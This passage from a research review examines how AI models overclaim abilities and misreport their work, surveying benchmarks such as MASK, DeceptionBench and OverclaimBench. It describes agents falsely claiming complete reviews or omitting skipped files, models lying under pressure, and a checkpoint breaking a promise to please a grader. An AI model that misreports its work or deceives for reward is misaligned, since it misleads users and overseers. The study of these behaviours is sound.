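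Contreras also found that self-descriptions of responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, correlated more strongly with ratings from other models (0.53) than with ratings from people (0.18). A study that relied on model judges could therefore make self-descriptions look more accurate than people would find them.

Measuring how much a model overclaims requires comparing the levels of its self-ratings and its behavior, because a model that overstates every tendency by 30 points can still show a perfect correlation between the two. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) made this comparison for altruism. Twenty-four models rated their own altruism on 15 statements, using a scale from 1 to 7, and then made 17 choices between helping others and serving one's own interests. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. The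 models' choices were 65.6% altruistic, about 12 points lower. Eighteen of the 24 models overstated their altruism by more than five points.

Differences between models in the gap between claimed and measured altruism are easier to interpret than the average gap. Grok 4 Fast claimed 89% altruism but chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed 81% and chose it 85% of the time. The average gap is harder to interpret because there is no basis for equating 77.5% on a rating scale with choosing the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. A different mix of scenarios could also shrink or reverse the gap without any change in the models.

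The scenarios also involved advising a friend, for instance on whether to keep $100 or donate all of it. A model could describe itself as generous and advise a friend to keep the money without contradicting itself. Andric acknowledges that this framing measures recommendations to others and proposes asking models to predict their own behavior. A tester could describe the 17 choices, ask the model how many times it would pick the altruistic option, and compare that number with its choices in a separate conversation.

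## Offering a reward for the overclaim

Models misjudge what they know and can do even when they are offered no reward for overclaiming. To test whether a reward makes this worse, a tester has to ask about the same tasks with and without the reward, and change nothing else in the prompt. Few published experiments do this for claims about ability. Several make similar comparisons for other kinds of statement, and a tester can learn from their problems.

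### The same tasks under four payoffs

The tester first has the model attempt a set of tasks to find out which ones it can do. Then, in fresh conversations, the tester asks the model "Can you do this?" about each task. The prompts for a given task differ only in a sentence about points.

| Condition | Sentence about points | Better-paid answer on a task the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Neither |
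| Claiming pays | A point for every "I can" | "I can" |
| Honesty pays | A point for every answer that matches the result of an attempt | "I can't" |
| Irrelevant reward | A point for answering on a single line | Neither |

The irrelevant reward is a control. Any mention of points may change how a model answers, perhaps by making the prompt look like an exam. If claims rise as much with the irrelevant reward as with a reward for claiming, the incentive to claim did not cause the rise.

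Suppose a model fails 200 of the tasks. It says "I can" to 40 of them (20%) under the neutral prompt, 52 (26%) when the prompt rewards claiming ability, and 24 (12%) when it rewards honesty. The difference between the two reward conditions is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Comparing the answers task by task would usually narrow that interval. The six-point rise from the neutral prompt could be chance, since its interval runs from about −2 to 14, so there is good reason to include both rewards.

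The payoff can't explain the 20% of tasks the model claimed under the neutral prompt, because that prompt offered no reward. The model may misjudge those tasks, or training may have left it with a habit of saying "I can". The honesty condition removed 16 of the 40 false claims, so the model may have had, but not used, some information that those tasks were doubtful. The 24 remaining claims could be sincere mistakes, or a habit too strong for a few points to change.

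The tester also needs tasks the model can do, to check whether it has started to deny more of its abilities. If the honesty payoff also cut the model's claims on 200 solvable tasks from 180 to 164, the same drop of eight percentage points, most of the apparent honesty would be general caution.

The prompt can also say whether anyone will compare the claims with the results. A model might claim less when it expects a check, even if the check doesn't affect its points, so the tester should run the conditions with and without one. But a prompt can't reward honesty without a check, because someone has to compare the claims with the results to award the points. For a fair comparison, the tester should therefore compare the 14 points with the result from a version of "claiming pays" that also announces a check.

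Finally, the tester should write each condition in several ways, since wording alone made a large difference in PhantomBench. With ten wordings of each condition, the tester can see whether the effect appears in most of them or depends on one phrase. The tester can also vary the size of the reward, using a scoring rule with a bonus to set it exactly.

### Orders and roles

The prompt "Say you can do every task, and you'll earn a point for each" both offers a reward and gives an order. A model that complies may be responding only to the order, in which case the test measures obedience and not the effect of the reward.

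Assigning a role can also implicitly tell the model to overclaim. If the prompt is "You are a sales agent and your goal is to win this contract", claiming an ability the model lacks is part of doing the job well. The model may be writing what such an agent would say, much as a novelist writes dialogue for a liar. Businesses do give models such roles, and the false claims may deceive customers, but they aren't evidence that the model gave up honesty for a reward.

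Testers can separate the effect of the role from that of the reward by giving some prompts the role, some the reward, some both and some neither. If the role alone raises claims as much as the role and reward together, the reward added nothing to the role's effect. Another condition can instruct the model to make the false claim without offering a reward, which shows how much obedience alone can change its answers. Studies of human overclaiming involved the same choice between telling students to make a good impression and offering applicants a well-paid task.

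### MASK: belief first, then pressure

The best-known test of honesty under pressure mixes temptations with orders. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that the model can state correctly or falsely, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about the fact neutrally, three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. In a separate prompt, they put the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal, such as drafting a press statement. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count a lie. (Whether a neutral answer reveals a real belief is a problem of its own.)

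The examples come in six types. One type asks about widely known facts, and another gives the model private facts in the system prompt and encourages it to tell the user something else. The other four ask the model to invent statistics, produce disinformation, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or confirm something false it said earlier.

Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. After GPT-4o had answered, Ren and colleagues asked it whether its statement had been true, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest.

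Honesty scores on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, now range from 42 to 96. Most of them were already on the September 2025 version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), so they provide little evidence about the newest models. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so it includes examples where the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Such cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses, according to Scale Labs, so a model with a score of 70 might have told the truth in only 40% of the examples.

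*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview from June 2026, describes full runs on seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which models trained with more computing power lie more, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts and were also among the most accurate.

Scale Labs estimates that between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask for the false position, as do about half in the disinformation category. A model that lies in response to those prompts is also doing what it was asked. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has changed the grading for a related reason. Its version, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on this version, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%.

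These rates are far below earlier ones. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1. But both the models and the grading differ, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training for honesty also reduced deception. Grading the same answers under both rules would show how much of the drop comes from the rule.

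The new rule could also excuse too much. When a model has private facts in its system prompt and tells a user the opposite, the user can't see that the model is playing a role. For a study of incentives, it would be better to keep those answers, label them, and compare them with answers to the same prompt without the role.

Even with better grading, MASK can't isolate the effect of an incentive, because its neutral questions and pressure prompts differ in role, audience and format as well as incentive. Contributors also wrote the prompts to catch particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates describe hard cases rather than ordinary use.

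In one part of the work, Ren and colleagues did compare matched conditions. They added a request for honesty to the same pressure prompts, which raised the honesty scores of two small Llama-2 models by 12 and 9 points, though the models still lied in many of the remaining cases. Nearly all the statements in MASK are about the world rather than the model's own abilities, so the benchmark shows that pressure can change how honest a model is, but not that pressure makes models overclaim.

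### Rewards and threats in DeceptionBench

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the payoff alone. Its 150 scenarios cover economics, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. Each appears with no inducement, with a promised reward, and with a threat or other pressure. The model acts either for itself or on behalf of a user, and gives its reasoning as well as its answer.

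They report that models with strong sycophantic tendencies deceived more when offered a reward, and models with self-interested tendencies deceived more under pressure. Deception also escalated over longer conversations.

Even without the inducement, though, each scenario includes a motive to deceive. In one, a salesperson decides whether to conceal a product's defect to raise sales. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a reward to a role that already favors deception. If a model already deceives because of the role, the reward can have little further effect.

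The result on longer conversations also needs caution, because extra turns can only raise the share of conversations that end in deception. After every honest answer, a second model rewrites the prompt to make deception more likely, stopping when the tested model deceives or the conversation reaches a limit. A model with a fixed 10% chance of deceiving on each turn would do so within five turns in 41% of conversations, even though its honesty hadn't changed. Comparing the deception rate on each turn with the rate from repeated attempts at the first prompt would separate the effect of the rewritten prompts from the effect of repetition.

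As in MASK, the scenarios mostly test claims about products, health, qualifications and similar matters.

### Exaggeration that grows with the payoff

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that gives models an incentive through a payoff formula. The model sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener who can't see the number. The listener wants to choose an action a as close as possible to ω. The model's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², which is highest when the listener chooses ω + b. When b is 0, the model and the listener both do best if a equals ω. When b is 0.12 and the listener believes every message, the model gains by adding 0.12 to the number it reports.

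Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending a message and the listener can't check it. Their standard theory predicts vague messages, since a listener who knows about the bias will discount exact figures. At b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, roughly "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

The researchers fixed the design before collecting any messages. They used four models, five values of b, 200 numbers and three prompts, which gave 12,000 messages. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one said that accuracy and honesty were important.

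The models almost always sent exact figures, and they shifted the figures upward. These are the reports predicted by the researchers' fitted lines when the true number is 0.5:

| Bias (b) | Report when the truth is 0.5 | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.507 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.532 | 0.032 |
| 0.08 | 0.561 | 0.061 |
| 0.12 | 0.582 | 0.082 |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues stress that the messages reveal much more than the theory predicts, which they count in favor of the models' truthfulness. A listener who knows the bias b can subtract it and recover nearly the whole truth, but one who takes the figures literally is misled, and more so as b grows. The inflation matters more for the study of overclaiming, because the reports were accurate when exaggeration brought no reward and inflated when it did.

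They also conclude that the choice between the payoff and honesty prompts made little difference. However, they compared the prompts on how much information the messages carried, which hardly changes when the same amount is added to every figure. An honesty prompt could therefore have removed the exaggeration without affecting their comparison. Reporting the size of the exaggeration separately for each prompt would show whether this happened.

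Some of the shift may also come from confusion or obedience. The prompt states what the sender wants, and a model could treat ω + b as the answer it is supposed to give. In a comprehension test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly named both sides' preferred actions in all 15 trials, GPT-4o in 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 10 and Llama-3.3-70B in one. Llama also inflated its reports, which is hard to explain as a calculated lie given its score on this test.

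The number in this game is unrelated to the model. To test overclaiming, a researcher could replace the number with the model's measured success rate on a type of task and have the listener decide how much work to give the model.

### Misreporting a move in a game

Some experiments test what models say about themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), the model secretly chose A or B, then sent the other player a free-form message before that player chose. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it misstated the model's choice. They had registered the plan in advance, and the person who classified the messages didn't know which condition each came from.

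Eight models each played 144 times per condition. In the competitive game, one player wins what the other loses, so a false message can help its sender. In the cooperative game, both players do best by coordinating. A third version offered no reward for any outcome. Two more versions each made one change to the competitive game. In one, the other player had already chosen before the message arrived. In the other, the prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong".

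| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | No rewards | Message too late | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight models (of 1,152) | 217 | 172 | 64 | 50 | 108 |

False messages fell from 19% to 4% when the message came too late to affect the other player. The rewards were the same in both versions, so mentioning rewards can't by itself explain the fall. This is fairly good evidence that the models misreported more when doing so could increase their reward. The prompts never told them to deceive.

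False messages were nearly as common in the cooperative game, although a player who wants to coordinate has good reason to tell the truth, so some of the models may simply have lost track of their choice or misread the game. Claude Opus sent 32 false messages in the competitive game and eight in the cooperative one, following the incentives much more closely than Llama 3, which sent 71 and 61.

Misreporting a move also differs from overclaiming, since choosing A is no more impressive than choosing B. Players may regard bluffing as part of such games, and these models date from 2024 or earlier. The design is still a useful template. For example, a model could report how many files it had checked, either before or after the person reading the report decides whether to hire it again.

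### Praise for caution or competence

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) varied the stated incentive for sounding confident. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems such as converting numbers between bases and finding the weekday of a date. One prompt praised hedging when unsure, and the other praised confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at each of two levels of reasoning.

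The model hedged in three or four of 24 runs when the prompt praised caution, and in one of 24 when it praised competence. At the higher level of reasoning, it got 19 right with praise for caution and 16 with praise for competence. It gave four confident wrong answers with praise for caution and eight with praise for competence. The researchers conclude that the praise changes the mix of errors more than the model's ability.

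These results are all in the expected direction, but the counts are too small to support the conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.35 for hedging in four of 24 runs against one of 24. If the praise had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time. Combining both levels of reasoning gives seven of 48 against two of 48, with a p-value of about 0.16. The p-value for the confident errors, taken as eight and four out of 24, is about 0.32.

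The experiment also had no neutral prompt, so even a clear difference wouldn't show whether praise for competence suppressed hedging or praise for caution produced it. Ahmed and colleagues detected hedging with a list of words such as "might" and "probably", which a model can add because the prompt asked for them, without becoming more accurate about what it knows. The model is free to download and small enough that repeating the experiment with a neutral prompt, several hundred runs and a stated probability for each answer would take little compute.

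### When the reward is looking reliable

Companies that sell AI models have an incentive to want overclaims, even when the prompt doesn't mention one, because customers prefer a model that seems reliable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, December 2026), a theoretical paper, analyzes how this incentive affects a model's answers.

In this setup, a company's model is worse on the user's topic than the company has advertised. The user doesn't know this and has an expectation about the answer. A model should depart from that expectation only as far as its evidence justifies, so answers far from the expectation make a model look well informed. The company therefore gains by having its model exaggerate.

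Let t be the distance between the model's honest estimate and what the user expected. If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the company's best policy is to report k × t, where k solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = [aβ_L/(1 − β_H)](k − 1)

Here β_L is the weight the estimate gives to the model's own evidence on this topic, and β_H is the weight it would give if the model were as good as advertised. Both lie between 0 and 1, and β_L is smaller.

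The left side is the benefit of exaggerating slightly more, and the right side is the added cost when a check reveals the truth. At k = 1, which is honest reporting, the cost is zero and the benefit is 1 − β_L/β_H. Some exaggeration therefore always pays. With β_L at 0.3 and β_H at 0.97, the values Cheng and Reshidi use in an illustration, the formula gives:

| Share of answers checked | k | Report when the honest estimate is 10 above what the user expected |
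|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 18.0 above |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 11.9 above |
| All | 1.06 | 10.6 above |

Checking a quarter of the answers removes most of the exaggeration, but some remains even when every answer is checked. A small exaggeration is hard to distinguish from an ordinary error even when the user learns the truth.

Users may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. Answers close to what the user believes then mostly go unchecked, so the company can gain by moving the model's answers toward that belief, which is sycophancy. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to about a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best policy then moves about 85% of the model's estimates toward the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

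The paper has no data on real models. It assumes that the company sets the reporting policy in advance, that the user knows the policy, and that evidence follows bell curves. The exaggerations it studies are estimates bolder than the evidence supports, which imply knowledge without stating it. Its result is still relevant to how to word a test in which claims are checked. "We will check some of your answers" doesn't specify how the answers will be chosen, so a model might say what the tester seems to expect. Stating that a random quarter of the claims will be checked avoids this problem. Comparing that prompt with versions that check none or all of the claims would show whether overclaims fall as steeply as the theory predicts.

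## Checking agents' reports against the record of their work

A tester can check an agent's report of its own work more fully than any claim discussed so far, because the transcript records what the agent did. If an agent says it read 240 files and the transcript shows it opened one, the statement is false, regardless of what the agent believed or what the files contain. With the earlier methods, the tester also had to search to confirm that a fake item didn't exist, grade an attempt to check a forecast, or, for MASK, estimate the model's belief.

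The transcript is better evidence of what the agent did than of the results. It shows whether the agent ran the tests, but finding out whether a change fixes a bug requires checking how the software behaves afterward.

### Five file reviews

Smyth and colleagues test only claims about actions. Their benchmark OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response is switched off, and recorded which lines an agent must see to find each one.

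| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Each of 12 models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models worked in their developers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Every set of files fit within the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so these models had room to read everything.

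No prompt offered a reward for a complete review, threatened a penalty for a partial one, or told the agent to hide anything. The prompts did ask the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Any overclaiming in the benchmark therefore occurs without a stated incentive.

To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines that appear in only one file. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in the results of the agent's tool calls, including search results. Seeing only the file's name in a list doesn't count. Reading by subagents, helper agents that can do part of the main agent's work, also counts.

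A run automatically gets the verdict "all files touched" if the agent touched every file. For the other runs, Claude Opus 4.8 compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classifies the report as an admission, which discloses the gap, or as an overclaim or an omission, the two misleading kinds described earlier.

The rule favors the agents because it checks only whether they touched each file, not how much of it they read. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing only 57% of the lines, but this doesn't count as an overclaim because it had touched every file. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half the lines, so a stricter rule would probably count more claims as false.

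The researchers also had the judge repeat its verdict on each incomplete run eight times, and for 91% of these runs it gave the same answer every time. Most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim, so the combined rate of misleading reports is more certain than the split between the two. Repetition can't catch a mistake the judge makes every time, but the paper describes 17 of the runs in enough detail for readers to check those verdicts themselves.

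### What the agents reported

The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it failed to mention the untouched files. The agent admitted the gap in the other 19.6%, so the agents were capable of reporting honestly. Across all runs, about 36% of reports made a false claim and 19% omitted the gap.

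These are the results for six of the models, each with 100 runs:

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

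Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled at almost the same rate but in different ways. When Fable misled, it nearly always made an explicit false claim, while Grok usually just didn't mention the gap. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok look far more honest than Fable.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, correctly, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't say that it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

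The rates depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by running them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The 80% figure comes from only five long, tedious review tasks, so it shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

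### Missed defects and subagents

Agents that claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The paper's headline claim that overclaiming agents miss defects at 1.8 times the rate comes from this comparison. But agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%.

The false claim doesn't seem to cause the misses. The agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Unread files explain most of the difference. The mix of tasks probably explains some of it, since admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. The false claim matters because it removes the user's reason to look again.

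Subagents can help with the unread files. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the models to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

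As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, so whether this result shows more dishonesty depends on the denominator. The runs that stayed incomplete with subagents may also differ from those that were incomplete without them. A main agent that delegates the reading receives only what its subagents send back, which may not show that one of them skipped some files. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

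### A trained incentive or carelessness

The prompts state no incentive, so the main possible explanations for the false reports are an incentive learned in training and carelessness. A careless agent loses track of what it has read, or assumes it has finished, and sincerely reports a complete review.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post based mostly on working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, argues that training gives models an incentive to overclaim. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to look as though it has done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts, especially those a program couldn't easily check, and then said it had finished. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks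 rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

Greenblatt suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than conscious deception. These are one user's impressions from unusually difficult projects. The post also describes a competing explanation, that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, perhaps because running out was risky in training. That would explain the incomplete work, but not why the report hid it.

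Højmark and colleagues found experimental evidence that training can make a model follow what it thinks a grader rewards. Besides the broken promises described earlier, they tested a task in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. Again, the late o3 checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, while the early checkpoint's depended on it much less.

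They also tested preferences with no moral content. In some invented documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while in others the preferences were swapped. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, its choices changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at following whatever the documents described.

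In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to broken commitments, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the unit tests failed, and decided to make a promise and break it. It didn't tell the user. But none of the experiments tested whether an agent exaggerates how much work it has done. They show that training can produce the kind of motive Greenblatt describes, but not that this motive produced the false reviews in OverclaimBench.

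Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have led agents to overclaim. Graders may have given high scores to convincing reports of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Fixing the first problem would require graders that compare the report with the transcript, and fixing the second would require harder training tasks that agents sometimes fail to complete.

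After finding that o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. We can't tell whether the training helped without a differently trained version to compare, but learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a possible task is unfinished.

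Some evidence also points to carelessness. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar argument and mistaken recognition for checking.

Carelessness explains other results less well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing count could explain why an agent claimed to have read 240 files when it had read 235, but it could hardly explain the same claim from an agent that had read only one.

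Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- Count errors in both directions. A careless agent should sometimes say it skipped files that it had in fact read. OverclaimBench can't show this, because a run that touched every file gets its verdict automatically, whatever the report says. The existing transcripts could be searched for such cases.
- Show the agent a list of the files it has opened just before it writes its report. This should correct most careless errors. An agent with a trained incentive to look finished might still claim a complete review, or switch to leaving the gap out.
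- Train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with a grader that sees only the final report for one copy and the whole transcript for the other. If only the first copy learns to overclaim, the grading is responsible.
- Use Højmark and colleagues' method, and teach one copy that graders reward reports that look complete and another that they reward candid ones. A careless agent, or one with a fixed habit of writing "I read all the files", should behave the same in both cases, but one that pursues the grader's approval should not.

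Asking the agent afterward whether it finished takes less work, and Greenblatt found that the models usually admitted right away that they hadn't. But admissions made on request have their own problems.

### Why other studies find different rates

Three other studies have measured false reports in less controlled settings. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that scientists and other users had sent to a commercial research agent. Three judge models read each run's answer and output files and tagged failures, including overclaiming. Zhang's Transluce study, which found the deleted test, used a judge model to look for "overselling" in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, and in Transluce's own coding sessions.

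Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also used SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled one report per session and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the record of the session, and another verified the result.

| Material | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench runs | Explicit false claim of a complete review | 35.9% |
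| K-Bench runs | Overclaiming, according to at least one of three judges | 54.4% |
| K-Bench runs | Overclaiming, according to at least two judges | 26.9% |
| K-Bench runs | Overclaiming, according to all three judges | 12.9% |
| SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |
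| SWE-chat work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% is low because it counts only severe cases. A case is severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. The judge had to resolve any doubt about severity in the agent's favor, and a second model then argued against each severe verdict. The figure also covers only the SWE-chat sessions. Across all of the roughly 8,600 sessions, including Transluce's own, the rate of severe overselling was about 1%.

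The threshold for counting a case as severe is high. In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user through a question tool, but the tool was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a case that didn't count as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link into the code itself, so it had some basis for the claim.

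The K-Bench rates vary because the judges disagreed. Of the runs that at least one judge tagged, fewer than a quarter were tagged by all three. The requests came without reference answers, so each judge had to decide whether the evidence supported a scientific claim, which is much harder than checking whether an agent opened a file. No human scored the runs, so we don't know which judge was most accurate.

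The two SWE-chat studies found similar rates, 34.7% and 37.2%, but measured different things. Zhang judged whole sessions, which can contain many reports, and counted a claim only if it would mislead a reasonable user. Yang and colleagues judged one report per session and also counted unsupported technical explanations. Their rate would presumably have been higher if they had judged whole sessions.

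A judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in each report. It caught 60% of the claims the researchers had marked as false or unsupported, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they gave it a procedure based on kinds of error they had seen before, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Counting the flagged claims would have understated the number of false or unsupported claims by about 24% with the plain question and about 4% with the detailed procedure.

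The two benchmarks' rankings of models differ even more than their rates. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of overclaiming, with 6.4% of its assessments tagged, compared with 32.6% for Claude Opus 5. In OverclaimBench's incomplete runs, Opus 5 misled least often and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the worst. Sol was also one of the three K-Bench judges and scored its own runs relatively generously. But even if it never tagged itself, the other two judges tagged at most 9.6% of its runs on average.

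More likely, the two benchmarks measure different behaviors. K-Bench's judges looked for conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and a model can avoid those while disclosing little about which files it skipped. The comparison also depends on the denominator. Sol made explicit false claims in 34% of all its OverclaimBench runs, and Opus 5 did so in 36%.

Yang and colleagues' examples also show that a test of actions misses many overstated claims. They classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Only 13 misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these actions, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user didn't have what they had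 asked for.

That sample contains only errors that users noticed, and users are more likely to notice that a program doesn't work than that the agent never opened a file. The true share of false claims about actions could therefore be much higher than 13 in 339. Even so, OverclaimBench provides such clear proof partly because it tests a narrow kind of claim.

### What the laboratories measure

AI developers themselves have started to track false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports released with new models) for its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

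A measure that counts only false claims will miss omissions, which accounted for about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench (213 of 622). Telling agents to report gaps and obstacles might reduce omissions.

If such an instruction helped, that would suggest agents often have the information but don't report it. Carelessness could still be a cause, since the instruction might also remind agents to check. The wording would probably matter, because OverclaimBench's prompts already asked agents to describe the scope of their review, and many still left out the gaps. An instruction such as "List every file you did not open" would be harder to answer vaguely, and easy to test.

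Training that penalizes an agent only for false claims can teach it to leave things out or hedge everything it says, so developers have to avoid that too. Yang and colleagues propose checking a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges too much. The method should give all three the same score for the work and give the accurate one the best score for the report.

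## Telling a lie from a mistake

If a model says it can do a task and then fails, its claim was false, but the model may have either misjudged its ability or lied. The same goes for a false "I can't". To tell a mistake from a lie, a tester needs evidence beyond the claim itself.

### Why the answer may be undetermined

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples of deception they can label with confidence. To call a model's transcript deceptive, researchers have to identify the model's beliefs and goals. These can be hard to discover, and there may be no single right answer, because several combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same behavior.

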